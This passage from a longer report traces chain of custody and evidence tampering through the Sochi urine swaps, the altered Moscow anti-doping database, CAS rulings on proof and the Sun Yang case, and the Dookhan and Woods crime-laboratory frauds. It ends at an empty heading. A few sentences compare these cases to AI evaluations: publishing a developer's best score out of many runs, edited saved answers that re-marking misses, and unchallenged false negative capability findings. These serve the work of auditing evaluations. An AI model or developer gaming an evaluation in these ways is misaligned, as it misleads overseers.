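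DNA testing could not detect a swap when the conspirators had replaced an athlete's urine with the same athlete's urine from months earlier. It was useful for athletes who joined the protected list late and might have had no clean urine in the freezers. The two women with male DNA in their samples were ice hockey players who hadn't been on the original list. One of them gave two samples, and both samples also had impossible amounts of salt.

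The marks are the most common evidence but need the most care, because finding them on every suspected bottle means little if honestly closed bottles have them too. A later batch from the Moscow laboratory offers a small check. The same expert examined 26 bottles from a list of samples that Rodchenkov knew contained drugs, and found marks on all but one. Rodchenkov had separately said that this bottle had not been swapped, which the expert didn't know. An expert choosing one bottle at random would have had a 1 in 26 chance of picking it.

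McLaren's report gives inconsistent counts of the marked Paralympic bottles, with all 21 in one passage and 18 in another. The total matters less than the samples where several kinds of evidence agree. Male DNA and an impossible level of salt in a woman's urine, inside a bottle with a marked cap, are very hard to explain without tampering. Chemical analysis can't show whether a given athlete knew about the swap.

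### Inspections and storage elsewhere

After Sochi, the Moscow laboratory routinely swapped samples. About once a month, Rodchenkov called in the FSB team to open 5 to 20 bottles. New rules in 2014 had made cheating harder by requiring laboratories to upload each sample's steroid profile, a set of natural hormone levels that stays fairly stable in one person. The laboratory therefore chose clean urine with a similar profile, sometimes mixing urine from two people. It also reported false numbers. For one athlete, it entered a normal testosterone ratio of 1.3 in WADA's system, while its internal database held the true figure of 6.7. McLaren's scientific adviser found the discrepancy when the laboratory's next director supplied the internal figure.

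In December 2014, after a German television documentary about Russian doping, WADA ordered the laboratory to keep all its stored samples and planned a surprise visit. The inspectors needed visas, so the ministry learned of the visit and warned Rodchenkov on 11 December. The next day the FSB team came to open bottles. Rodchenkov also had 1,417 older samples destroyed, which were past the 90-day minimum storage period. The inspectors arrived on 17 December and found about 3,000 samples in a store that could hold 8,000 to 10,000.

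WADA took away 3,571 samples on that visit and two later ones. Among the samples listed as likely swaps, McLaren found eight whose DNA either didn't match the athlete's other samples or came from two people. The inspectors came too late to stop the swaps, but once WADA had the bottles, the laboratory could do nothing more to hide what it had done.

Storing samples with an outside party protects them only if they leave before anyone can tamper with them. After the 2013 athletics world championships in Moscow, the sport's federation ordered the samples sent to Lausanne, but the Moscow laboratory swapped some of them before shipping them. The samples from the 2012 London Olympics, by contrast, had never been in Russian custody. The Moscow laboratory had secretly tested athletes before those Games to check that the drugs would leave their bodies in time, and 15 of the 78 athletes on its lists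 won medals in London. The International Olympic Committee later retested stored London samples with better methods. By December 2016, ten of the 15 had lost their medals.

A simple change to the A and B system would be to send the B bottle straight from the collection station to a different laboratory. A corrupt laboratory could still report a false negative on A, but it could no longer tamper with B to match. Shipping and storage would cost more, and somebody would have to test some B bottles even when A was negative, since an athlete with a clean result has no reason to request a B test.

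### A new bottle that opened after freezing

The Swiss company Berlinger, which made the Sochi bottles, introduced a new model in 2017. In January 2018 a WADA-accredited laboratory in Cologne reported that it might be possible to open the new bottles by hand after freezing them. The organisers of the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics, then weeks away, went back to the previous model.

Opening the Sochi bottles had taken a state security service and special tools, whereas exploiting the new weakness took only a freezer, which every anti-doping laboratory has for storing urine. A replacement seal can resist the last known attack and still fail in ordinary use. The requirement for independent tests through three cycles of freezing and thawing addresses this fault. But a bottle that passes may still be vulnerable to methods its testers didn't think of, and a custodian has years to try them.

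### The Moscow database

The Moscow laboratory kept its results in a laboratory information management system (LIMS). Whistleblowers gave WADA a copy of the database in November 2017, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative. WADA also wanted the original, with the underlying measurements, so that it could bring cases against athletes. In September 2018 WADA reinstated Russia's suspended anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that Russia hand over the data by 31 December and complete any retesting of samples by the following June, the Sports Integrity Initiative reported.

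The Investigative Committee, a Russian state body, controlled the original data. It had sealed off the laboratory's samples in June 2016 for a criminal case against Rodchenkov. WADA's team came in December 2018 but left without the data. The Russian side objected that the team's equipment was not certified under Russian law, according to The Moscow Times' *Doping-Clock Ticking on Russia as WADA Prepares for Report* (2019). The team returned in January and copied the data. WADA's president called this "a major breakthrough for clean sport" in The Moscow Times' *WADA Says It Has Recovered Doping Data From Moscow Lab* (2019).

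When WADA compared the two versions, it found thousands of differences, but it couldn't tell from these alone which copy had been altered. If WADA had held a hash of the database from 2015, it could have settled the question in minutes. Without one, its investigators had to look for traces of editing on the Russian disks. Russian officials said the laboratory's server had used three of these disks continuously, which would have spread the creation dates of recorded activity over months. But the Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) reported that all recorded activity on each disk had a creation date on a single day (14 August 2015, 5 July 2016 or 6 July 2016).

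WADA's compliance committee concluded that somebody had deleted and altered data in December 2018 and January 2019, after WADA had demanded the data and just before the team copied it. According to the committee's report, as quoted by the Russian news agency TASS, whoever did this also set back the dates on computers and files to make the data seem unchanged since 2015.

The Investigative Committee of Russia denied this. It said its experts had found the files authentic, and that the laboratory's former managers had logged in to the database from the United States and Germany in 2015 and 2016. Those logins might explain some early changes, but they can't account for the later ones. The compliance committee found no evidence of remote access after 9 June 2016, the Sports Integrity Initiative reported, and the Investigative Committee itself had said such access became impossible that July,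 two and a half years before the later changes were made. RUSADA's own director, Yuri Ganus, thought the discrepancies pointed to deliberate tampering, according to Sport Resolutions.

At Sochi, the people guarding the bottles were cheating, so the seals and locked rooms protected the fraud. In the database case, the custodian again controlled the original, but WADA had a copy that the custodian couldn't reach. That copy was known to exist, but it didn't deter whoever changed the original. They may have hoped to discredit the copy, since the compliance committee found that the Russian authorities had also fabricated evidence.

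The copy helped more in exposing the tampering than in repairing the damage. WADA had identified 298 athletes with the most suspicious data. Tampering put the cases of 145 of them in doubt, according to Athletics Illustrated, and a source close to WADA expected many of these cases to fail. To save them, WADA would have needed an early copy of the underlying measurements as well as the database.

WADA opened formal proceedings against RUSADA on 17 September 2019 (The Moscow Times, 2019) and later declared it non-compliant, with penalties lasting four years. In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the finding but reduced the period to two years. For those two years Russia could not compete at the Olympics under its own name or flag, though athletes who met the conditions could take part as neutrals. WADA also stopped the Moscow laboratory from analysing blood for athletes'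 long-term records, the only anti-doping work it had still been allowed to do (The Moscow Times, 2020).

RUSADA (2021) called the court's view of the evidence flawed and one-sided, and complained that it was being punished over data it "never had any access" to. The complaint is partly fair, because RUSADA could neither protect the database nor hand it over. WADA could penalise RUSADA because RUSADA had agreed to its rules, but it had no such power over the Investigative Committee, which controlled the evidence.

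## Anti-doping disputes: who must prove what

Many serious disputes about doping samples end at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland. Athletes can appeal there against a sports federation's ruling, and so can WADA if it thinks the ruling is too lenient. Usually three arbitrators hear the case, one nominated by each side and a third who presides. The loser can ask Switzerland's highest court, the Swiss Federal Tribunal, to annul CAS's decision, but only on narrow grounds such as an arbitrator's bias.

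### The standard and the burden of proof

WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) requires the organisation accusing an athlete to prove its case to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the panel, which must consider how serious the accusation is. This standard is higher than a balance of probability (more likely than not) but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. WADA compares it with the standard most countries use for professional misconduct. When an athlete has to prove something, a balance of probability is usually enough.

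Two presumptions make the accuser's task easier. The panel must presume that a testing method is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after consulting scientists, or if it was peer reviewed. An athlete who wants to challenge the method must first notify WADA, which can then join the case. The panel must also presume that an accredited laboratory followed WADA's laboratory standard when it analysed the sample and kept custody of it.

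To rebut the presumption about the laboratory, the athlete must prove on a balance of probability that the laboratory departed from the standard. The athlete must also show that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the positive result, which is easier than proving that it did. The burden then passes back to the accuser, who must prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the departure did not cause the result. Similar rules apply to mistakes in collecting or handling a sample, and to a failure to tell the athlete when the laboratory will open the B bottle.

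These rules are already in the 2021 Code, which applies until the end of 2026. WADA's *Redline 2021 World Anti-Doping Code and 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* shows one relevant addition, a comment that even an allegedly "fundamental" breach cannot cancel a positive result unless the breach could reasonably have caused that result. The drafters also considered "uncorrectable non-conformities", presumably faults serious enough to void a result whatever their effect. According to an early summary, WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, they made no change on that point.

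### An invented example

Suppose a rower's A sample tests positive for a steroid and the B sample confirms it. The national anti-doping agency gives the panel both laboratory reports. Because of the two presumptions, it doesn't have to call the technician as a witness or prove that each step was done correctly. If the rower doesn't challenge the results, the agency will almost certainly win.

The rower obtains the laboratory's records, which show that her A sample went through the instrument straight after another athlete's sample that contained a lot of the same steroid. Suppose the laboratory standard requires a run with a clean liquid in between, and the records show none. The laboratory replies that the technician did the clean run but forgot to record it. The rower must persuade the panel that the technician more likely than not skipped it.

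If she succeeds, she calls a chemist to explain that traces of the earlier sample could have stayed in the instrument and produced her result. She doesn't have to prove that they did. If she had found only a misspelt name on a form, she would fail at this point, because a spelling mistake couldn't have caused a positive steroid test.

The agency must now show that leftover steroid was not the cause. It would probably win if it proved that the laboratory analysed the B sample a week later on another instrument, after a clean run, and found the same steroid at about the same level. But if the laboratory had run the B sample on the same contaminated instrument, the agency would probably lose.

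### The Sochi appeals

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) had no positive tests when it punished Russian athletes for doping at the Sochi Games, because the conspirators had replaced the incriminating urine. It banned the athletes from the Olympics for life, and 42 of them appealed. CAS (2018) decided 39 of the cases on 1 February 2018, days before the Pyeongchang Games. It cleared 28 athletes and reinstated their Sochi results, but found the other 11 guilty and reduced their life bans to exclusion from Pyeongchang.

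An athlete is normally liable for a banned drug in their urine whether or not they meant to take it. In *Aleksandr Zubkov v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)*, the CAS panel refused to extend that rule to urine that somebody else had swapped, because a stranger could then make an innocent athlete guilty by tampering with a bottle. The IOC therefore had to prove that Zubkov, a bobsledder, had done something to help the swap and knew or should have known it was likely. Proof that Russia ran a swapping scheme could not establish either point.

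The panel found most of the evidence against Zubkov too weak on its own:

| The IOC's evidence or allegation | The weakness |
|---|---|
| Zubkov was on the list of protected athletes | No witness had seen him take the drugs, and McLaren assumed that not every protected athlete was doping |
| He left his bottles loosely closed | The IOC's expert could show this for only one bottle, and officials had also checked that bottles were tight |
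| He sent out pictures of his doping control forms | The IOC had no witness and no copy of a message |
| Rodchenkov remembered swapping his urine on 23 February | Rodchenkov's diary for that day did not mention it |

The panel also found the marks inside the bottle caps unconvincing. The IOC's expert had considered only two explanations, normal use and forced opening, and not others such as damage in transport. He had examined just 11 bottles to learn what marks normal use leaves. He tested forced opening on empty bottles with caps turned no further than 11 of 15 clicks, because forcing a tighter cap left obvious scratches and once broke the bottle. If the athletes had closed their bottles fully, as they all testified, his method of opening them would have left more visible marks than he found.

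The salt was much stronger evidence. Zubkov's sample from 23 February 2014 contained 847 millimoles of sodium per litre. Male athletes at the 2010 Vancouver Games averaged 95, with a standard deviation of 49, so his figure was about 15 standard deviations higher. Both sides' salt experts agreed that no human body could have produced that concentration. DNA tests nevertheless showed that all the urine in the bottle was his.

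The panel reasoned from the two findings that nobody had a reason to add salt to the original urine, because its density already matched the figure on the form, so the urine in the bottle must have been a replacement. The replacement was also Zubkov's, so somebody must have had a supply of his clean urine, and the panel saw no plausible way to collect it without his knowledge. In the case of Alexander Legkov, a cross-country skier, CAS (2018) found that the circumstantial evidence could not make up for the lack of direct evidence.

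WADA (2018) expressed "serious concern" about the rulings because it considered all 39 athletes part of the Russian doping programme. According to RTÉ's *CAS clears 28 banned Russian athletes*, the IOC regretted that the panels had not taken the proven manipulation into account. But CAS was right to ask for evidence about each person, because even if 90% of the athletes had knowingly taken part, punishing all 39 would have meant punishing about four innocent people.

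This approach still depended a good deal on luck. Salt revealed a swap only when the stored urine had been much too dilute, and the panel noted that added water leaves no obvious trace. Rodchenkov also remembered swapping Zubkov's sample of 5 February, but its salt level was normal. Some guilty athletes may have escaped because their stored urine had a density that required little or no salt.

The 28 athletes had won their appeals, but the IOC still declined to invite them to the next Games, in Pyeongchang, saying that the lack of a sanction did not confer "the privilege of an invitation", VOA reported. In 2020 CAS ruled on three biathletes whose names were on the protected list and whose bottles had scratch marks. CAS was again reluctant to support punishment merely because the evidence suggested they might have doped, according to Sports Integrity Initiative (2020).

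### Sun Yang and the broken container

Sun Yang, a Chinese swimmer with several Olympic gold medals, stopped a sample from reaching the laboratory rather than disputing a laboratory result. According to CAS's *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Sun Yang & Fédération Internationale de Natation*, a team from IDTM, which collected samples for the swimming federation FINA, came to test him in Hangzhou on the night of 4 September 2018. The officer in charge showed her IDTM card and a general letter in which FINA authorised IDTM to collect samples. The nurse showed a nursing certificate, and the male assistant, who was to watch Sun give urine, showed his national identity card.

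Sun signed the form and gave two blood samples. He then noticed that the assistant had been photographing him, and examined everyone's papers again. The assistant withdrew, and because he was the only man on the team, the team could no longer collect a urine sample. Sun's doctor arrived and, after consulting a superior by telephone, objected that the nurse and the assistant had no papers linking them to IDTM. Sun's advisers decided that the team could not take the blood samples away.

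The officer warned Sun that this could have serious consequences, but under pressure the team handed over the blood containers. She also said that no IDTM equipment could stay behind, so a security guard broke one container with a hammer to get the blood out, while Sun held up his phone as a light. The tube of blood inside survived, and Sun's doctor kept it, but the broken chain of custody made it unusable for testing. Sun also tore up the form.

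FINA's doping panel acquitted Sun in January 2019. It held that the nurse and the assistant lacked proper documents, so the whole collection was void and the blood was "medical waste". The panel still thought he had been foolish to risk his career on winning a dispute over documents.

WADA appealed, and in February 2020 CAS unanimously found Sun guilty of tampering. The collection standard required official documents "such as an authorisation letter from the Testing Authority", and the panel decided that FINA's general letter was enough. WADA's guidelines recommended naming individual collectors, but the guidelines weren't binding. The panel also noted that IDTM had collected tens of thousands of samples with the same kind of letter, and that Sun's reading of the rule might put all those samples in doubt.

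Sports Integrity Initiative's *Is the ISTI the only standard, or the minimum standard* (2021) questions whether meeting the collection standard should be enough. The panel's heavy reliance on a witness who had helped to draft the standard is also a concern, because organisations that write a rule have an advantage if a tribunal asks its drafters what an unclear sentence means.

Sun had served a three-month ban in 2014, so the rules required CAS to double the usual four-year ban to eight years. In December 2020 the Swiss Federal Tribunal annulled the award over past social media comments by the panel's president, Franco Frattini. One of his tweets included the words "yellow face Chinese monster", according to *Sun Yang Eligible For 2024 Paris Olympics*. The other two arbitrators stepped down, and three new ones heard the case from the beginning.

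The second panel also found Sun guilty, both of refusing the test and of tampering. It considered him reckless, particularly for refusing to let the blood leave (CAS, 2021), and banned him for four years and three months from February 2020. In January 2021, new rules had replaced automatic doubling of the ban with a range. The minimum was the old ban plus the usual ban for the new offence (3 months + 4 years), and the maximum was still eight years. Both panels considered four years the right starting point, but Sun's ban was much shorter under the new rules.

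### Objecting without destroying the sample

Under an established CAS rule, athletes who think a collection is improper must still give the sample "whenever physically, hygienically and morally possible". Otherwise, they could avoid every test by finding something to object to. Beijing Institute of Technology's *孙杨仲裁案的争议焦点和仲裁庭裁决*, a commentary on the first award, quotes the rule from an earlier case called Azevedo.

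An athlete who objects to a test can still give the sample "under protest" and complain afterwards. In *Sun Yang is found guilty of a doping offense* (2020), CAS distinguished between questioning the collectors' accreditation while they keep the intact samples and destroying the containers so that nobody can test the blood later. If Sun had let the collectors take the blood, a panel could have heard his complaint and still thrown out a positive result, but no ruling could make the test possible again once the samples had left the collectors' custody.

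The rule's exceptions also matter. FINA's panel thought Sun had a compelling reason not to let the assistant who had photographed him watch him urinate. That reason did not apply to the blood sample, which a nurse had already drawn and sealed.

Giving a sample under protest protects the evidence better than it protects the athlete. If Sun's blood had tested positive, he would have had to show that the missing papers could reasonably have caused the result. An inadequate letter could not cause a positive test. A nurse's lack of training might conceivably lead to contamination, but most complaints about credentials would fail. WADA could make this fairer by guaranteeing a prompt ruling on the complaint itself and penalising collectors who break the rules, even when the result stands.

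### Speed, cost and independence

CAS can decide cases quickly. According to CAS's *Alexander Legkov v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)*, Legkov appealed on 2 November 2017 and won 91 days later, though he didn't receive the reasons until 23 April 2018. Sun's case took far longer. The second CAS award came more than two and a half years after the visit, and the Swiss court rejected his last challenge in February 2022. Lenz & Staehelin, the firm that represented WADA, counts six decisions by that court in *Final CAS Award in Sun Yang case upheld by the Swiss Supreme Court*.

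The delay did not hurt Sun at first. FINA had not asked for a provisional suspension, so he could compete at the 2019 world championships, and CAS let his results stand. His rivals had to race against a swimmer CAS later banned. A suspension would have protected them, but if CAS had then acquitted Sun, he would have already lost more than a year of his career.

CAS made the Legkov award "without costs", with one stated exception, so the arbitrators' fees need not ruin an athlete, but the cost of lawyers and experts can. Zubkov's case involved four forensic experts and two specialists in salt. Sun had six lawyers at his second hearing, against WADA's three, but few athletes could pay for such a team. Without such help, a rower with an ordinary income might never find the missing clean run in the laboratory's records. In AI evaluations, the party being tested would often have the advantage,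 since a large developer can usually outspend the evaluator.

Sun's case also shows how hard it is to secure independent arbitrators. His side challenged WADA's first nominee twice. The nominee then resigned, saying that the complaint had no merit but that he wanted to save time. Sun's side also challenged the replacement, without success. These challenges did not uncover the president's tweets, which became an issue only after the award. CAS's *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Mr Sun Yang & Fédération Internationale de Natation* stresses that the new arbitrators did not know Frattini and considered the evidence afresh. The Swiss court's review therefore worked, but checking the president's public statements before the first hearing could have saved more than a year.

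After a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights, CAS changed its rules in 2019 to let athletes in disciplinary cases request a public hearing, according to Swimming World's *Sun Yang & FINA Vs WADA Verdict To Be Announced By CAS*. Sun requested one and got it. A public hearing lets outsiders judge the arguments, but an arbitrator can still hide a bias.

### Does the laboratory deserve the benefit of the doubt?

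Sports Integrity Initiative (2021) complained that the rules treat an athlete as "always guilty" until the athlete proves otherwise. That is not true in general, because 28 athletes won their Sochi appeals when the IOC failed to prove its case. The complaint is much more accurate for athletes who test positive, since the laboratory's report and the presumptions will usually be enough to convict them.

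The main defence of the presumption is practical. IDTM collected more than 13,500 samples for FINA alone between 2016 and 2018. If agencies had to prove every routine step in each disputed case, hearings would be slower and more expensive, and an athlete could delay a ban by questioning every step. The presumption is also fairly easy to overcome once the athlete has proved a relevant mistake, because the agency then has the harder task.

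The mistake is hard to prove because the laboratory keeps the records. Suppose the panel in the rower's case thinks there is a 40% chance that the technician skipped the clean run, and a 50% chance that skipping it would explain the result. The chance that the result is wrong is then 20%. But the rower has not shown that a mistake was more likely than not, so the panel must presume that the laboratory followed its procedures. If the panel instead thought there was a 60% chance that the technician skipped the run, the chance of a wrong result would rise only to 30%, but the agency would have to disprove contamination and might well lose.

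The presumption also covers custody. The Moscow laboratory was accredited while its staff were swapping urine samples, so if it had falsely reported a positive result for an athlete the ministry disliked, a panel would have started by presuming that it had handled the bottles properly. The presumption is reasonable for honest laboratories that make occasional mistakes, but an athlete who alleges fraud needs evidence that the laboratory doesn't control.

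## Crime laboratories: custody records and what they missed

In a drug trial, the prosecution has to show that the powder the chemist tested is the powder the police seized. Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (United States Code, 2011) requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an item is what the party presenting it claims. The evidence is sufficient if a reasonable jury could believe the item is genuine, even if the judge does not.

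Suppose an officer seals powder in a numbered bag on Monday and a chemist opens the bag on Friday, but nobody recorded who had it on Wednesday. A judge would usually admit the powder and let the defence tell the jury about the gap. Lawyers say such a gap affects the weight of the evidence (how far the jury trusts it) but not its admissibility (whether the jury sees it). The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this approach in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), saying that prosecutors must establish the chain of custody but don't have to have everyone who handled the item testify. In *USA v. Danny Turner*, Judge Van Bokkelen likewise rejected a crack dealer's argument that the government had not established a proper chain, and the federal appeals court let the conviction stand.

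This is sensible when someone has merely forgotten to sign a form. It gives less protection when no jury learns of the gap, and most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, without a trial.

A custody record can help show that the chemist tested the right bag, but even a perfect one can't show that the result is right. The first is a question of authenticity and the second is a question of reliability. One example in the rule, 901(b)(9), blurs the two because it lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that a process gives accurate results. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, Professor Imwinkelried has called for its repeal. The rules committee's reporter agreed in October 2025 that the wording confuses the two questions, but advised against repeal because it might disrupt the authentication of other evidence.

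### Who has to testify

The main issue in *Melendez-Diaz* was whether a laboratory certificate could replace the person who did the test. Prosecutors had shown the jury notarised certificates identifying a substance as cocaine, without calling the analysts to testify. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the certificates were testimony. The Confrontation Clause, which lets defendants question the witnesses against them, therefore entitled Melendez-Diaz to question the analysts. The majority thought questioning analysts would help expose fraudulent and incompetent ones.

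In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), Elizabeth Rast had tested the drugs and written notes and a signed report, but she left the laboratory before the trial. Another analyst, Greggory Longoni, told the jury what Rast's records showed and then gave his "independent opinion" of what each item was. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Arizona's argument that Longoni was only explaining his own opinion. It held that when a stand-in repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and those statements support it only if true, they are being used as evidence that what they say is true.

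The justices didn't decide whether Rast's records were "testimonial", which roughly means made for use in a prosecution. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024) explains that the Constitution bars such statements only if they are also testimonial, so the case went back to Arizona. A laboratory can avoid the problem by having a second analyst repeat the test, if enough of the drug is left. The second analyst can then answer questions about their own work, whereas Longoni could not know whether Rast's notes were true.

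### Copying a disk without changing it

Opening a file on a seized laptop can change the data on it, because the operating system updates dates and logs. An examiner therefore connects the disk through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read the disk but not write to it. The examiner copies every bit, including the remains of deleted files, to make an image. If the original and the image have the same hash, the examiner seals the original and then works only on copies of the image. An expert for the other side can take another copy, check its hash and repeat the analysis.

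Rule 902(14) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Courts, 2024), in effect since 2017, lets a qualified person certify in writing that a copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. The technician then doesn't normally have to authenticate the copy in court, but the other side must receive notice and a chance to challenge the certificate. According to the committee's notes to *Rule 902*, a defendant can accept that the copy is exact and still deny having put the files on the disk.

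The hash also reveals only changes made after the examiner computes it. If WADA's team had hashed the Moscow laboratory's disks in January 2019, the copies would have matched originals that somebody had already altered. Some originals also change without tampering. A solid-state drive may erase deleted data whenever it has power, so its hash can differ a week later. The first image may then be the only stable record.

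Courts may eventually require stronger proof of authenticity for digital evidence that someone could have faked. The U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes a possible Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. If the opposing side gave enough reason to suspect a fake, the party presenting the item would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. That is a higher standard than persuading a judge that a jury could reasonably find the item authentic.

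### Samples that left without a record

Annie Dookhan worked at the Hinton drug laboratory in Boston, part of the state institute that had issued the certificates in *Melendez-Diaz*. The best account of her conduct is the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory* (2014). The investigators reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed over 40 people.

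The laboratory kept two custody records. When a chemist collected samples, an evidence officer scanned their barcodes into a database called FoxPro, and both people were supposed to initial a paper logbook. On 16 June 2011 an evidence officer was typing in test results when she noticed that Dookhan's name didn't appear automatically beside them, as it should have. Dookhan had 90 samples, but neither record showed them leaving the safe. On 20 June her managers looked at the blank lines in the logbook. By the next day somebody had filled them in with the date 14 June and the initials of an evidence officer who hadn't been at work since the managers looked.

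Dookhan had also taken 30 samples in May. The evidence office supervisor said she had blamed the missing entries on a computer glitch. If so, FoxPro had given a warning that time too. Several times, when a chemist's name was missing, the supervisor had told staff to type it in and carry on. Physical security was also poor. Dookhan's key to the testing area opened the evidence safe, as did every other chemist's key that investigators could try.

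More than 99% of samples nevertheless had complete custody records. The laboratory received about 50,000 samples a year, and for 2006 to 2012 investigators found 196 with no record of going to or from a chemist, including Dookhan's 120. Another 1,144 were in FoxPro but lacked one or both sets of initials in the logbook, and many of these had no connection to Dookhan. An auditor who checked only the custody records would have rated the laboratory highly.

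### How Dookhan invented results

Two chemists were supposed to test each sample. The primary chemist did quick tests, such as adding a chemical to see if the colour changed, then dissolved a little of the drug in a vial. A second chemist tested the vial's contents with a more reliable instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its parts. Dookhan admitted that she had skipped some of the required tests, a practice known as dry-labbing. When the instrument's result didn't match hers, the vial came back to her, and she sometimes tampered with the replacement vial to turn a negative result into a positive one.

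The second chemist formed an independent opinion but tested a vial that Dookhan had prepared. Investigators found no evidence that Dookhan had altered the drugs in the evidence bags, so testing a fresh portion from the bag could expose a false result, while retesting the vial would have confirmed it. An auditor of an AI evaluation can similarly mark the saved answers again or get new ones from the checkpoint, but marking the saved answers again can't reveal that somebody edited them.

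Dookhan also falsified checks on the instrument itself. Chemists ran a known mixture of cocaine and codeine through it to make sure it could detect both. On four days in May 2011 it detected neither, but Dookhan recorded that it had detected both, then signed the record again as the quality-control reviewer. Her division's director approved the record without looking at the instrument's output.

Her share of negative findings was in the middle of the laboratory's range, so comparing her overall results with other chemists' wouldn't have exposed her.

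### The warnings that managers explained away

Dookhan's output was the most visible warning sign. In 2005 she tested 8,777 samples, while the next most productive chemist of that period averaged 3,640 a year. After *Melendez-Diaz*, chemists spent much more time in court and everyone's output fell, but hers soon recovered. In 2010 she tested 6,466 samples, against 3,329 for the next chemist, and spent about 200 hours at court. In an 1,800-hour working year, that would leave about 15 minutes for each sample. This gave managers good reason to watch her work, though it isn't proof of fraud, because marijuana is quick to test and she seemed to work unpaid overtime.

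| When | What colleagues noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Dookhan processed 617 samples in a month; her supervisor considered 150 to 350 normal | Managers audited a month of her paperwork and told her to complete her forms |
| Spring 2011 | A senior chemist secretly checked her discarded microscope slides to see if she was doing the tests | A union official warned him against defaming a colleague |
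| March to May 2011 | She forged two colleagues' initials | The laboratory's supervisor took one forgery as a sign that she was rushing |
| June 2011 | She took 90 samples without a record, and somebody forged the logbook | Managers had her write the laboratory's procedures and let her finish the samples she had |
| Late summer 2011 | Two chemists reported more forgeries and the false instrument checks | The division's director called it a "personnel matter" |

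The audit of her paperwork came close to exposing her. One of the samples was a residue she had reported as cocaine. The instrument had detected no cocaine in the first two runs, but had given a strong signal for it in the third. The managers didn't look at the instrument's data, so they missed the change.

Linda Han, who directed the wider group of laboratories, told the local district attorney in February 2012 that there was no evidence the breach had affected the samples or the results. Nobody had retested the samples. Dookhan testified 32 times between late June 2011 and February 2012, after her managers knew about the 90 samples, and cross-examination didn't expose her. Defence lawyers had little to question her with, because the laboratory normally gave prosecutors only the instrument run that confirmed the reported result and left out earlier runs that disagreed. This made the laboratory's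 results seem more consistent than they were, much as a developer can do by testing many versions of a model and publishing one score.

### What retesting could recover

Investigators reconstructed the missing runs from raw data stored on the instruments. They found 10,821 samples that chemists had run more than once and picked out 3,980 with inconsistencies. They then dropped samples that a handheld scanner had confirmed, that police could no longer supply, that were too small to retest or that hadn't led to a penalty for anyone, along with 47 steroid samples they had included by mistake. That left 645, and an outside laboratory was able to test 609 of them. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Supplemental Report Regarding the Hinton Drug Laboratory* (2016) gives the results:

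| What the outside laboratory found | Samples |
|---|---|
| The same drug | 551 |
| The same drug, plus others | 34 |
| The same drug, but by only one of two required methods | 6 |
| A different controlled substance | 7 |
| No controlled substance | 11 |

The original result was clearly wrong for 18 samples, or 3%, and the Inspector General concluded that inaccurate tests were not widespread. That is fair for this group, but the rate can't be applied to all of Dookhan's work. The group covered every chemist, and investigators chose the samples because they looked suspicious, which would raise the rate. They also left out samples that the state police had already retested or that no longer existed, which could lower it. A retest that matches the original result also doesn't prove that the first test took place, because a chemist who guesses that white powder from a cocaine arrest is cocaine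 will usually be right.

The courts had to decide what to do about cases that nobody could check. The state's highest court at first refused to throw out all the affected convictions at once. Justia's *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* records that the court reconsidered after prosecutors listed more than 20,000 defendants. It then told prosecutors to drop the cases they could not or would not retry. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2017) announced in April that it had ordered the dismissal of 21,587 cases. Many of the test results were probably correct, but the state could no longer show which ones, and the Innocence Project's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court to Vacate 21,587 Drug Conviction Cases* points out that nobody can know how many of those defendants were innocent.

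### Yvonne Woods and the deleted DNA values

Yvonne Woods, who analysed DNA for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI) for decades, is known mainly for hiding positive results, whereas Dookhan turned negative results into positive ones. *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty to manipulating data* (Gionet and McRae, 2026) reports that investigators accused Woods of deleting values in more than 30 sexual assault cases. She allegedly reported that a sample contained no male DNA when the test had found some, or had found possible contamination that called for a retest. Investigators also accused her of leaving samples out of tests and repeating tests until she got the result she wanted.

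A laboratory that finds no male DNA in such a case will often stop testing, so deleting a value saves work and can end the search for a suspect. A false "nothing found" is also unlikely to be challenged. A victim who hears that the laboratory found no male DNA has little reason to suspect the analyst, unlike a defendant wrongly accused of having cocaine, who has every reason to demand a retest. In a dangerous-capability test, a false finding that the model can't help with a weapon would also probably go unchallenged, because the developer will be glad to accept it.

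An intern discovered the problem in September 2023 after noticing that information was missing from a case Woods had handled in 2018. Woods told investigators that she had changed data to finish cases faster, according to an arrest affidavit described in ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026). A colleague had questioned her testing as early as 2014. In 2018 CBI took her off DNA work after an accusation of data manipulation, then let her return.

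CBI reviewed more than 1,000 cases from 1994 to 2023 and asked South Dakota's investigators to look into Woods because she was a CBI employee. In June 2026 she pleaded guilty to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant, and prosecutors dropped 100 other counts. A Jefferson County judge sentenced her to 10 years in prison on 8 September (Bordelon, 2026, *A legacy of doubt*).

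Woods' work is still affecting other people's cases. Michael Clark left prison in 2025 after 12 years, when a court overturned his murder conviction. Prosecutors said they would try him again, and the local district attorney said the DNA evidence was not the only problem in the case. In two other killings, prosecutors accepted plea deals with shorter sentences because they feared that Woods' involvement would lead to acquittals. Other defendants have challenged their convictions. ABC News reported that the state's costs could exceed $11 million.

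### What an auditor has to look at

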